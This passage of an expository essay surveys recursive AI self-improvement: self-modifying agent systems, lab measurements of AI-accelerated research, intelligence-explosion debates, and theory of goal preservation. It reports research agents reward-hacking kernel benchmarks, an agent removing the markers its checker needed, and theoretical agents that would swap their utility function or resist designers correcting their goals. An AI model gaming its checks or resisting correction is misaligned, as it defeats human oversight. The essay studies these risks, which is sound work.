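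The gap between those two figures suggests that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is worth having on a run that costs many millions of dollars, but it shortens a 100-day run by only one day. Robeyns and colleagues point out that such results may speed up the training of the model that AlphaEvolve relies on. Any benefit went to a successor rather than to the model that did the work, and people decided which kernel to optimise and how to test it.

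A faster kernel does not always help in practice. Srikanth and colleagues also tested their research agents on kernels, which had played no part in selecting them. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train small neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted it as reward hacking when an agent improved the visible score without a matching benefit in training.

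The original research agent did this in 55% of 38 cases. The rate fell to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the last one, compared with 39% for Weco's human-built agent. Nobody had selected for this decline, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an added instruction reminding the model that hidden tests would score its work. The last agent also dealt honestly with a broken scoring program that crashed on every test case if a single case failed, adding a small patch to prevent the crash.

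The drop from 55% to 32% is encouraging, but nearly a third of cases still involved misleading gains. The patch also means the agent had some influence over how its own evaluator ran. It used that influence to make a repair, whereas the Darwin system's agent removed the markers its checker needed.

### When the test has nothing left to distinguish

All these experiments depend on some test or check, and most use one that stays the same throughout. Suppose two versions of an agent both solve all 50 problems in a benchmark. One may be much better than the other, but the search can't select it by score because their scores are the same. Well before agents reach a perfect score, the unsolved problems may be too few, or too badly made, to separate a real improvement from luck.

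The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes an attempt to solve this by letting the test improve along with the agent. The name comes from a Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place, and biologists use it for the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do. A test that every agent passes stops guiding the search, but a better agent can still turn up by chance, and ELITE's agents improved without any task scores. Alex Iacob, who led the work, therefore put it a bit too strongly in saying that the test sets a ceiling on how good such an agent can become.

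The system, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, set out in detail, searches in stages:

1. During a stage, one AI evaluator stays fixed and judges every agent. The agents can improve, but the standard does not move.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tries them on examples with trusted answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded.
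3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator.
4. The software then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they no longer mean the same thing.

The trusted examples are there to stop agents and evaluators from drifting together towards work that only they think is good. Suppose the system's estimate of each evaluator's accuracy is off by at most η. It picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, so a new evaluator's true accuracy, Q, satisfies

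Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The factor of 2 is there because the new evaluator's estimate could be too high by η while the old one's is too low by η. If estimates are accurate to within two points, for example, a replacement can make the evaluator at most four points worse. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the trusted examples, so its value depends on their quality.

The researchers compared the Red Queen system with a version of the Huxley system whose evaluator never changed. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The benchmark's own tests still scored the code, but the Red Queen system added an AI code reviewer that improved during the search. For the same amount of searching, the two systems did about equally well. The Huxley version then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving.

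| Pass rate on unseen tasks, by the model's reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple scaffold | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Scaffold from the fixed-evaluator search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Scaffold from the Red Queen search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Both searches ran the model at low reasoning effort, and both scaffolds helped most at that setting. At high effort, the scaffold from the fixed-evaluator search was no better than the simple one, and the Red Queen scaffold's lead shrank to under three points. The model can evidently supply some of what a scaffold adds by thinking longer. On Polyglot, the Red Queen system scored only slightly higher than the system it was compared with, 71.7% to 69.9%, but it needed less searching to reach that score.

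No benchmark can measure whether a new research paper is good, so the writing tasks had to rely on the evaluators' judgment. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate overall.

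A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the Red Queen system's best writer, compared with 21.8% from the rival system's. This is weaker evidence than the coding results because no human reviewed the papers and one of the AI reviewers came from the same search as the writer.

The choice of judge affected the results for mathematical proofs. The best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for a system that people had designed. When the researchers left their own grader off the panel, the agent lost its lead, scoring 4.03 against 4.08. It still beat the agent from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60 with the same graders. An evaluator that changes during the search seems to help the search continue, but the gains need checking by a judge that did not develop alongside the agent.

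The Red Queen system still relies on some fixed standards. People chose the trusted examples, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that those examples may limit how good an evaluator can become. They try to push beyond that limit by penalizing evaluators for their past mistakes. The University of Cambridge describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far it can go.

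### What each system could alter

None of these systems changed the architecture of the model it ran on, and most did not change its weights either. People always set some outer part of the process.

| System | What it could alter | What it could not alter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its prompts, tools and control loop | The model's weights; the rule for choosing versions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' code, including the tools they used to edit themselves | The model; the tests; the choice of parents; the step that suggested improvements |
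| ELITE | Its scaffold | The model; the scripts that rejected broken versions |
| Hyperagents | The code that did the task and the code that made changes | The model; the tests and task data; the choice of parents, except in a preliminary trial |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search, prompts and memory | The models; the hidden data; the rule for accepting rewrites |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its agents, their AI evaluators and the agent that edited both | The models; the trusted examples; the software that ran the search |
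| SEAL | Its weights, through training material it wrote | The architecture; the training method; the questions that scored it |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels and other code, including code for training later models | The weights of the models proposing the changes; the tests that people supplied |

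## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An AI with full permission to redesign itself might make a few improvements and then run out, as EURISKO did. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to help produce the next. Chalmers assumes that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion, which he calls the "proportionality thesis." If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it could design would be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other could design. He considers this the most crucial assumption in his argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

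His example of how it could fail is a chain in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains add up to about 21% in total, however many generations follow. Steady gains of 10% pass a hundredfold after 49 generations. Other patterns are possible too, and small differences between them matter a great deal. In this table, the first machine has an intelligence of 1:

| Gains in successive generations | Intelligence after 10 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
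|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, … | 4.4 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … | 1.9 | Never: levels off below 2.7 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.3 | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.2 | Never: levels off at about 1.21 |

If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, the whole chain stays below three times the starting level. The growth in the fourth row has no limit, but it would not count as an explosion. However, the thesis does not have to hold forever. Chalmers points out that a hundred or so generations would be enough, if that many gains are enough for superintelligence.

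The table counts generations, and at two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years. Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", in which AI researchers run on the processors they design. If two years of their work doubles processor speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole series takes four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling, but Chalmers thinks that a large gain in speed could have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence diminished. The four-year schedule assumes that everything the researchers need speeds up along with their processors, but a chip factory would not.

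There is also no scale on which "10% more intelligent" has an agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He wants a scale that fits ordinary judgments of intelligence, but he also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. That version needs only a "self-amplifying" ability, one that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, but how far other abilities would keep up with an explosion in programming ability is an open question.

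### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, attacks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect explosive growth after that. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and many accounts of an explosion require something much faster. He thinks a claim of such fast growth needs unusually good evidence, because rapid growth often flattens out. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

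Thorstad expects improvement to flatten mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems are just as hard no matter who works on them.

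As ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress could still speed up, though, because better AI would also do more research. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling doubles the research it does per month. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, each one still takes a year. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. If each needs 1.5 times as much, they take 12, 9 and then about 7 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

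The chip figures are less discouraging than they look by this standard. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If chip designers had become more than 14% more productive with every doubling, and nothing else had held them up, chips would have improved faster and faster. The drug figures are much worse. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already allow for declining research productivity, so the dispute is over how steeply it declines and how much research ability each improvement adds.

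### Bottlenecks and the return on hardware

Thorstad thinks that each improvement may add little. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

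Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess and Go, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody has shown that odds of winning are the right measure either. Defenders of an intelligence explosion need a measure that grows fast and whose growth makes a system proportionately better at designing AI.

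His remaining objections concern things that research alone cannot speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better AI needs chips, power stations and factories, which take time to build, and the smallest parts of a transistor are approaching the size of atoms. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI. Bottlenecks are a convincing reason to doubt growth towards infinity but a weaker reason to expect modest growth, because research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

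Chalmers gives little positive evidence for proportionality. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. He adds that the example is about design ability rather than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right. The second would matter less to Chalmers's version with a self-amplifying ability, but that version would need evidence about that ability.

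The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Thorstad also criticises, put the issue in a formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort a given gain requires. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, growth is proportional to I and therefore exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, growth is proportional to I², and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. Bostrom supported the second case by assuming that computer capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad's eighteenfold figure shows that the effort was far from constant, so the doubling is poor evidence that improvement gets easier as machines get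 smarter.

### Compilers, science and small innovations

Other sceptics doubt that improvements compound within a single mind. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the writer Ted Chiang used the example of a compiler. A programmer with a slow compiler that produces slow programs writes the source code for a better one. The old compiler translates this code into a slow program that produces fast programs. The new compiler then translates its own source code, producing a fast version of itself that also produces fast programs. Repeating this step brings no further improvement unless someone first writes better source code.

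Yudkowsky used compilers to make nearly the same point in 2008, so defenders of seed AI can accept the example. They would say that a compiler has to preserve what a program does and never looks for a better compiler design. An AI that could write the better source code would be doing the step that Chiang left to the programmer. The example shows that a program can work on itself without its improvements compounding, but not that an AI able to do the programmer's job would also stop after one round.

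François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilisation. In his view, most of what a person can do comes from language, books and tools that other people made, so a better brain alone would achieve much less than people imagine. He also pointed out that science already improves itself recursively, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. But he judged that it advances at a roughly constant rate, even though the number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially.

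Yudkowsky replied in the same year that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that such systems improve only in a straight line. He also objected to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems. The real world is highly structured, and human brains cope well with problems that evolution never prepared them for, such as space travel. These are good replies to Chollet's most general claims. The economic graph gives weaker support to Yudkowsky's own conclusion, because an economy can grow exponentially for a century without exploding. His better answer, about culture, is that scientists have never been able to upgrade their brains, so their record may be a poor guide to researchers who can.

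In his debates with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson objected that most progress comes from many small innovations scattered across the economy rather than from a few large insights. A single project would then be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, because it would have to make thousands of innovations on its own while its rivals could share or trade theirs. Yudkowsky replied that the differences between humans and chimpanzees suggest that a few changes to a mind's design can matter enormously.

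Hanson may be right about the size of innovations, but improvements could still compound. AIDE² improved through a few modest rewrites, and a company with thousands of AI agents could collect small improvements quickly. Hanson himself has suggested that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months or weeks. His argument is mainly about whether one machine would leave everyone else behind.

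### The loop inside AI companies

Chollet and Chiang both thought that recursive improvement happens in societies of people and tools. An AI company is a small society of this kind. Its staff direct many copies of its models, the models write code and monitor experiments, and the results go into training runs that produce the next models. The gains can compound even if no program in this loop rewrites itself.

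*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) measured how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. Before June, agents worked less in total than the people in the research organisation. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers were also contributing code faster, and each was running more experiments. But an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, and OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

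Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer estimates of how often agents finish researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures measure useful work more closely than a count of hours does. The differences between tasks also show where a bottleneck could form, since people must still do the tasks that agents fail at.

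Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it depends partly on the judgment of the kind of system it measures.

If people had previously done the 26% of the work that Claude leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster even if Claude's part took no time. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

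### How much faster the models improve

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the result more directly. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Overall, METR concluded that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

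*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists some reasons for caution. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

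METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Progress can also speed up without any help from AI. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A new training technique can evidently more than double the pace by itself, which on a graph looks much like the early part of runaway self-improvement.

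**From faster models to faster researchers.** If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute (the computing power used to train it) and the efficiency of its algorithms, so capability's growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

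Suppose compute and algorithms had each been adding one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, or three times their old rate. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty about AI's share.

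But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else.

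Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her figure but supports it only mildly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

The amount of code that researchers write is a poor measure of research progress. Kwa, another METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that if researchers had spent half their time on coding and half on other essential work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would at most double the useful code they produce. They could write far more than that only if much of the extra code was less valuable, for instance because it tested ideas they would once have dismissed.

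### Compute as a bottleneck

Cotra's calculation holds the compute for experiments to its usual growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers had become much more productive would have a strong reason to give them more computing power. He uses a similar formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

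software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if that compute also doubles. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but research compute, which is used to try out ideas, is separate from training compute.

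Whether the acceleration came from AI's help or from extra compute matters for compounding, even if AI's help is what made the compute worth buying. A better model can be copied onto more chips immediately, but it cannot produce the chips. If half of the acceleration came from a growing supply of chips, that half will last only as long as the company can keep increasing its supply faster than before.

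OpenAI's September figures contain some indirect evidence that its researchers are short of compute. In August, the company imposed security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. The speed of this shift suggests that researchers already had useful work waiting to run, although the company may also have simply wanted to keep expensive chips busy.

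Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, more than larger training runs have. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The importance of algorithms makes a fast loop of self-improvement easier to imagine, because an AI can help find a better algorithm without waiting for a new data centre. But Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true, because a company may need far more compute to discover how to train a model than to train the final version.

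Kaplan also published a graph showing the fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after pretraining alone. The loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, but it wouldn't reflect any improvement in post-training, even one that made the model a much better researcher.

### Faster research and compounding

METR's estimate compares the average pace of progress in two periods, so it cannot distinguish a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration. After a doubling of speed, AI tools may add nothing more, and progress would continue at a faster but constant rate. The faster progress could also produce AI that speeds up research threefold, then fivefold, so that progress keeps accelerating.

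Cotra argues that even a steady doubled pace would be significant. Since ideas get harder to find, a company that progresses twice as fast also runs into harder problems twice as fast. Its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI must contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. If she is right, some feedback is already occurring, though so far it may only offset the rising difficulty. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

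METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR's finding is more direct evidence about the near future than Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming. It does little to answer his long-term argument, which allows for fast progress while easy improvements remain and predicts difficulty only after many improvements.

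The evidence for compounding would be stronger if the pace of improvement kept rising from one period to the next after researchers subtracted the effects of extra compute and new staff. It would also help to know whether each new model is better than the last at improving models, since a higher benchmark score could reflect other skills. The small tests of this with AIDE² and Hyperagents found no clear lasting advantage. A company could run a larger test by giving an old model and a new one the same research problems, the same number of chips and the same few weeks, then comparing the models they produce.

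## Whether a system that upgrades itself keeps its goals

If designers give an AI wide powers to upgrade itself, the upgrades might make it more capable but also change its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a March 2008 talk that a capable AI would try to prevent its goals from changing. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the program works. Saying that such a system "wants" something describes only how it chooses actions and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

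### Why a system would protect its goals

Such a system can change its own software. A chess robot that finds a faster way to search for moves will play better in every later game. Lasting improvements like this help with almost any other goal, and Omohundro concludes that these systems will be strongly motivated to improve themselves.

The same reasoning makes them careful. His example is an agent that loves books until a bad change to its code, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, that is about the worst change it could make. He therefore expects a system to study itself in detail before it changes anything, and to write out its goals explicitly so that later versions pursue the same goals when they make their own upgrades.

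Omohundro thinks self-improvement will also make a system's preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on every trip. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such circles behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. But an agent must give up one of the preferences in a circle to remove it, and the circle gives no reason to drop one rather than another. An AI that starts out with muddled goals may have no definite goals to preserve, and its first upgrades could settle what its goals are.

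Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. First, a utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for every second in which its stored utility function has the value zero. Second, a utility function could take up so much memory that deleting the parts unlikely to matter would be worthwhile. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is the most realistic. A system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show the change to its rivals, because a threat to retaliate is more believable from an agent that wants to carry it out.

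### Three ways to judge a changed self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states Omohundro's informal argument mathematically and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

One example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its own utility function with one that always returns 1. The question is whether a sufficiently clever agent would type that command.

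In the model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function or decision rule it will have at the next step. It values an action as

value now = utility at this step + γ × (value from the next step on)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. With utilities of at most 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

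The formula leaves open which utility function scores the future, the present one or the one the agent will have by then. It also leaves open whether the agent expects its present decision rule to go on choosing its actions, or the rule it has just switched to. Everitt and colleagues name the three agents by how they settle these points:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment.
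- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if no change had taken place.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts what its changed self would actually do.

To put numbers on the chess case, suppose that honest play earns 0.6 per step. Suppose also that an agent with the easy goal would play carelessly, because any move satisfies it, and would earn 0.1 per step by the original standard. With γ at 0.9, the totals from the next step on are:

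| Agent | Value it sees in keeping its goal | Value it sees in the easy goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to the easy goal is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. The agent might then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal, but it might accidentally wreck its own decision-making because it sees no harm in doing so. They also proved that if the realistic agent's first decision rule is optimal, every later rule it adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function.

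Hibbard (2011) had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but for an agent that changes itself only when it sees a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the goal an agent keeps is a good one. A realistic agent whose goal is to collect reward would leave that goal alone, but it might tamper with the chess program so that the program sends a reward of 1 after every move. Omohundro describes the same danger in a robot told to maximise the number in its register of games won, since it could increase the number without winning any games. He thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world, which is much harder for "be helpful" than for chess.

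A realistic agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goal. If they had built it to learn their values gradually by updating its utility function, it would have a reason to switch off the learning and keep its first guess. So the agent that best preserves its goals is also the hardest to fix, which is a serious problem if nobody can specify the right goal at the first attempt.

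### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always finds the best action and knows exactly which actions will modify it. No real system meets that standard. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked what happens to an agent that falls slightly short of it.

Their main case is an agent whose choices can cost it up to a small amount, ε, of the best total it could expect. If this agent can modify itself, then by step t it may have become worse than its original version by as much as

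min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

on average. The first quantity grows exponentially, and the second is everything there is to lose.

The growth comes from discounting. With γ at 0.9, anything 44 steps away counts for slightly less than 1% of what it would count for today. Suppose the agent tolerates errors of up to 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total of 10. It could then adopt a decision rule that works perfectly for 44 steps and is worthless from then on, because the discounted loss is less than 0.1. People who still depend on the agent at step 45 would get nothing of value from it. Under the same assumptions, an agent that could not change its decision-making would still be within 0.1 of the best at that point. Weaker discounting delays the collapse, which could take about 460 steps with γ at 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance.

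Mistakes of knowledge are less dangerous. Suppose an agent always picks the action it judges best, but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ at 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Tětek and colleagues found that wrong beliefs about the world also cause a loss that does not grow. Such an agent never drifts far because its knowledge is nearly right and it never adopts a change that looks worse to it.

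These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't predict that a typical agent would do so badly. The model lets the agent change itself without limits or oversight, whereas a company would probably notice that its system had stopped working. The loss also wouldn't matter to designers who cared as little about the distant future as their agent does. But designers often add discounting just to make the calculation manageable, and then the agent may be careless about a future that matters to them. Telling the agent about its own imprecision may not help much, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

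### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A stricter agent could refuse any upgrade that it has not proved safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which would then approve another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or does nothing of importance. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it is safe. The successor uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The agent can establish from the successor's code that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe. To complete its own proof, the agent must also be able to infer "this action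 is safe" from "the successor has proved this action safe".

The agent can't avoid this step by checking every proof in advance, because it doesn't know which proofs the successor will find. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it would gain little by building the successor. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses chess to illustrate a similar point. A player facing a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win. The agent needs that sort of general confidence in its successor.

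**Löb's theorem.** A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the missing step, although the step looks harmless. Suppose a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement is provable in the system, then it is true. Then the system can also prove the statement itself.

Suppose the agent accepts, as one of its axioms, that everything its axioms prove is true. The axioms then prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem they prove that 0 = 1. From this contradiction, the agent can prove anything, including that a disastrous successor is safe.

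The proof of the theorem depends on a self-referring sentence. Let P be any statement, and assume the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". Let L be a sentence constructed to mean "if L is provable, then P". The system can reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then so is the fact that L is provable. Together they give P, so P is provable too.
2. By the assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
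3. That is exactly what L means, so L is now proved.
4. Since L is provable, P follows from step 2.

An agent can still trust axioms weaker than its own. Let T₀ be a basic theory of arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₃ can approve a successor that reasons with T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can't approve any successor in this way.

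Starting with T₁₀₀ only delays the end to the hundredth generation. The sequence still ends if the first agent uses a theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. That agent can trust every theory on the list, but its first successor has to use a particular one. If the successor uses the millionth, a million generations are left.

Each step down also weakens the agent's reasoning, which self-improvement was supposed to strengthen. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster called a hydra, which grows new heads after every cut. The player always wins eventually. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for a hydra of any given height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general statement, but an agent that passes from T₁ to T₀ can no longer prove it.

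### How far later work has repaired the problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to stop the descent, but neither gives an agent beliefs that a sensible person would want it to have. In one, each theory in an endless chain trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. The condition always holds, but the theories can't prove that it does. In the main version of this method, the theories "prove" that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

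The other method uses a number, k, whose value the agent never learns. An agent may trust its successor's proofs if k is greater than zero, and k falls by one with each generation. Someone outside the system can show that k could be as large as anyone likes, so the chain can continue for any number of generations. But it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports a more natural result, from work with Benja Fallenstein. Certain agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors if they can first prove that their environment is well behaved in some basic ways. Soares showed that a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, is one such environment if it has a particular structure.

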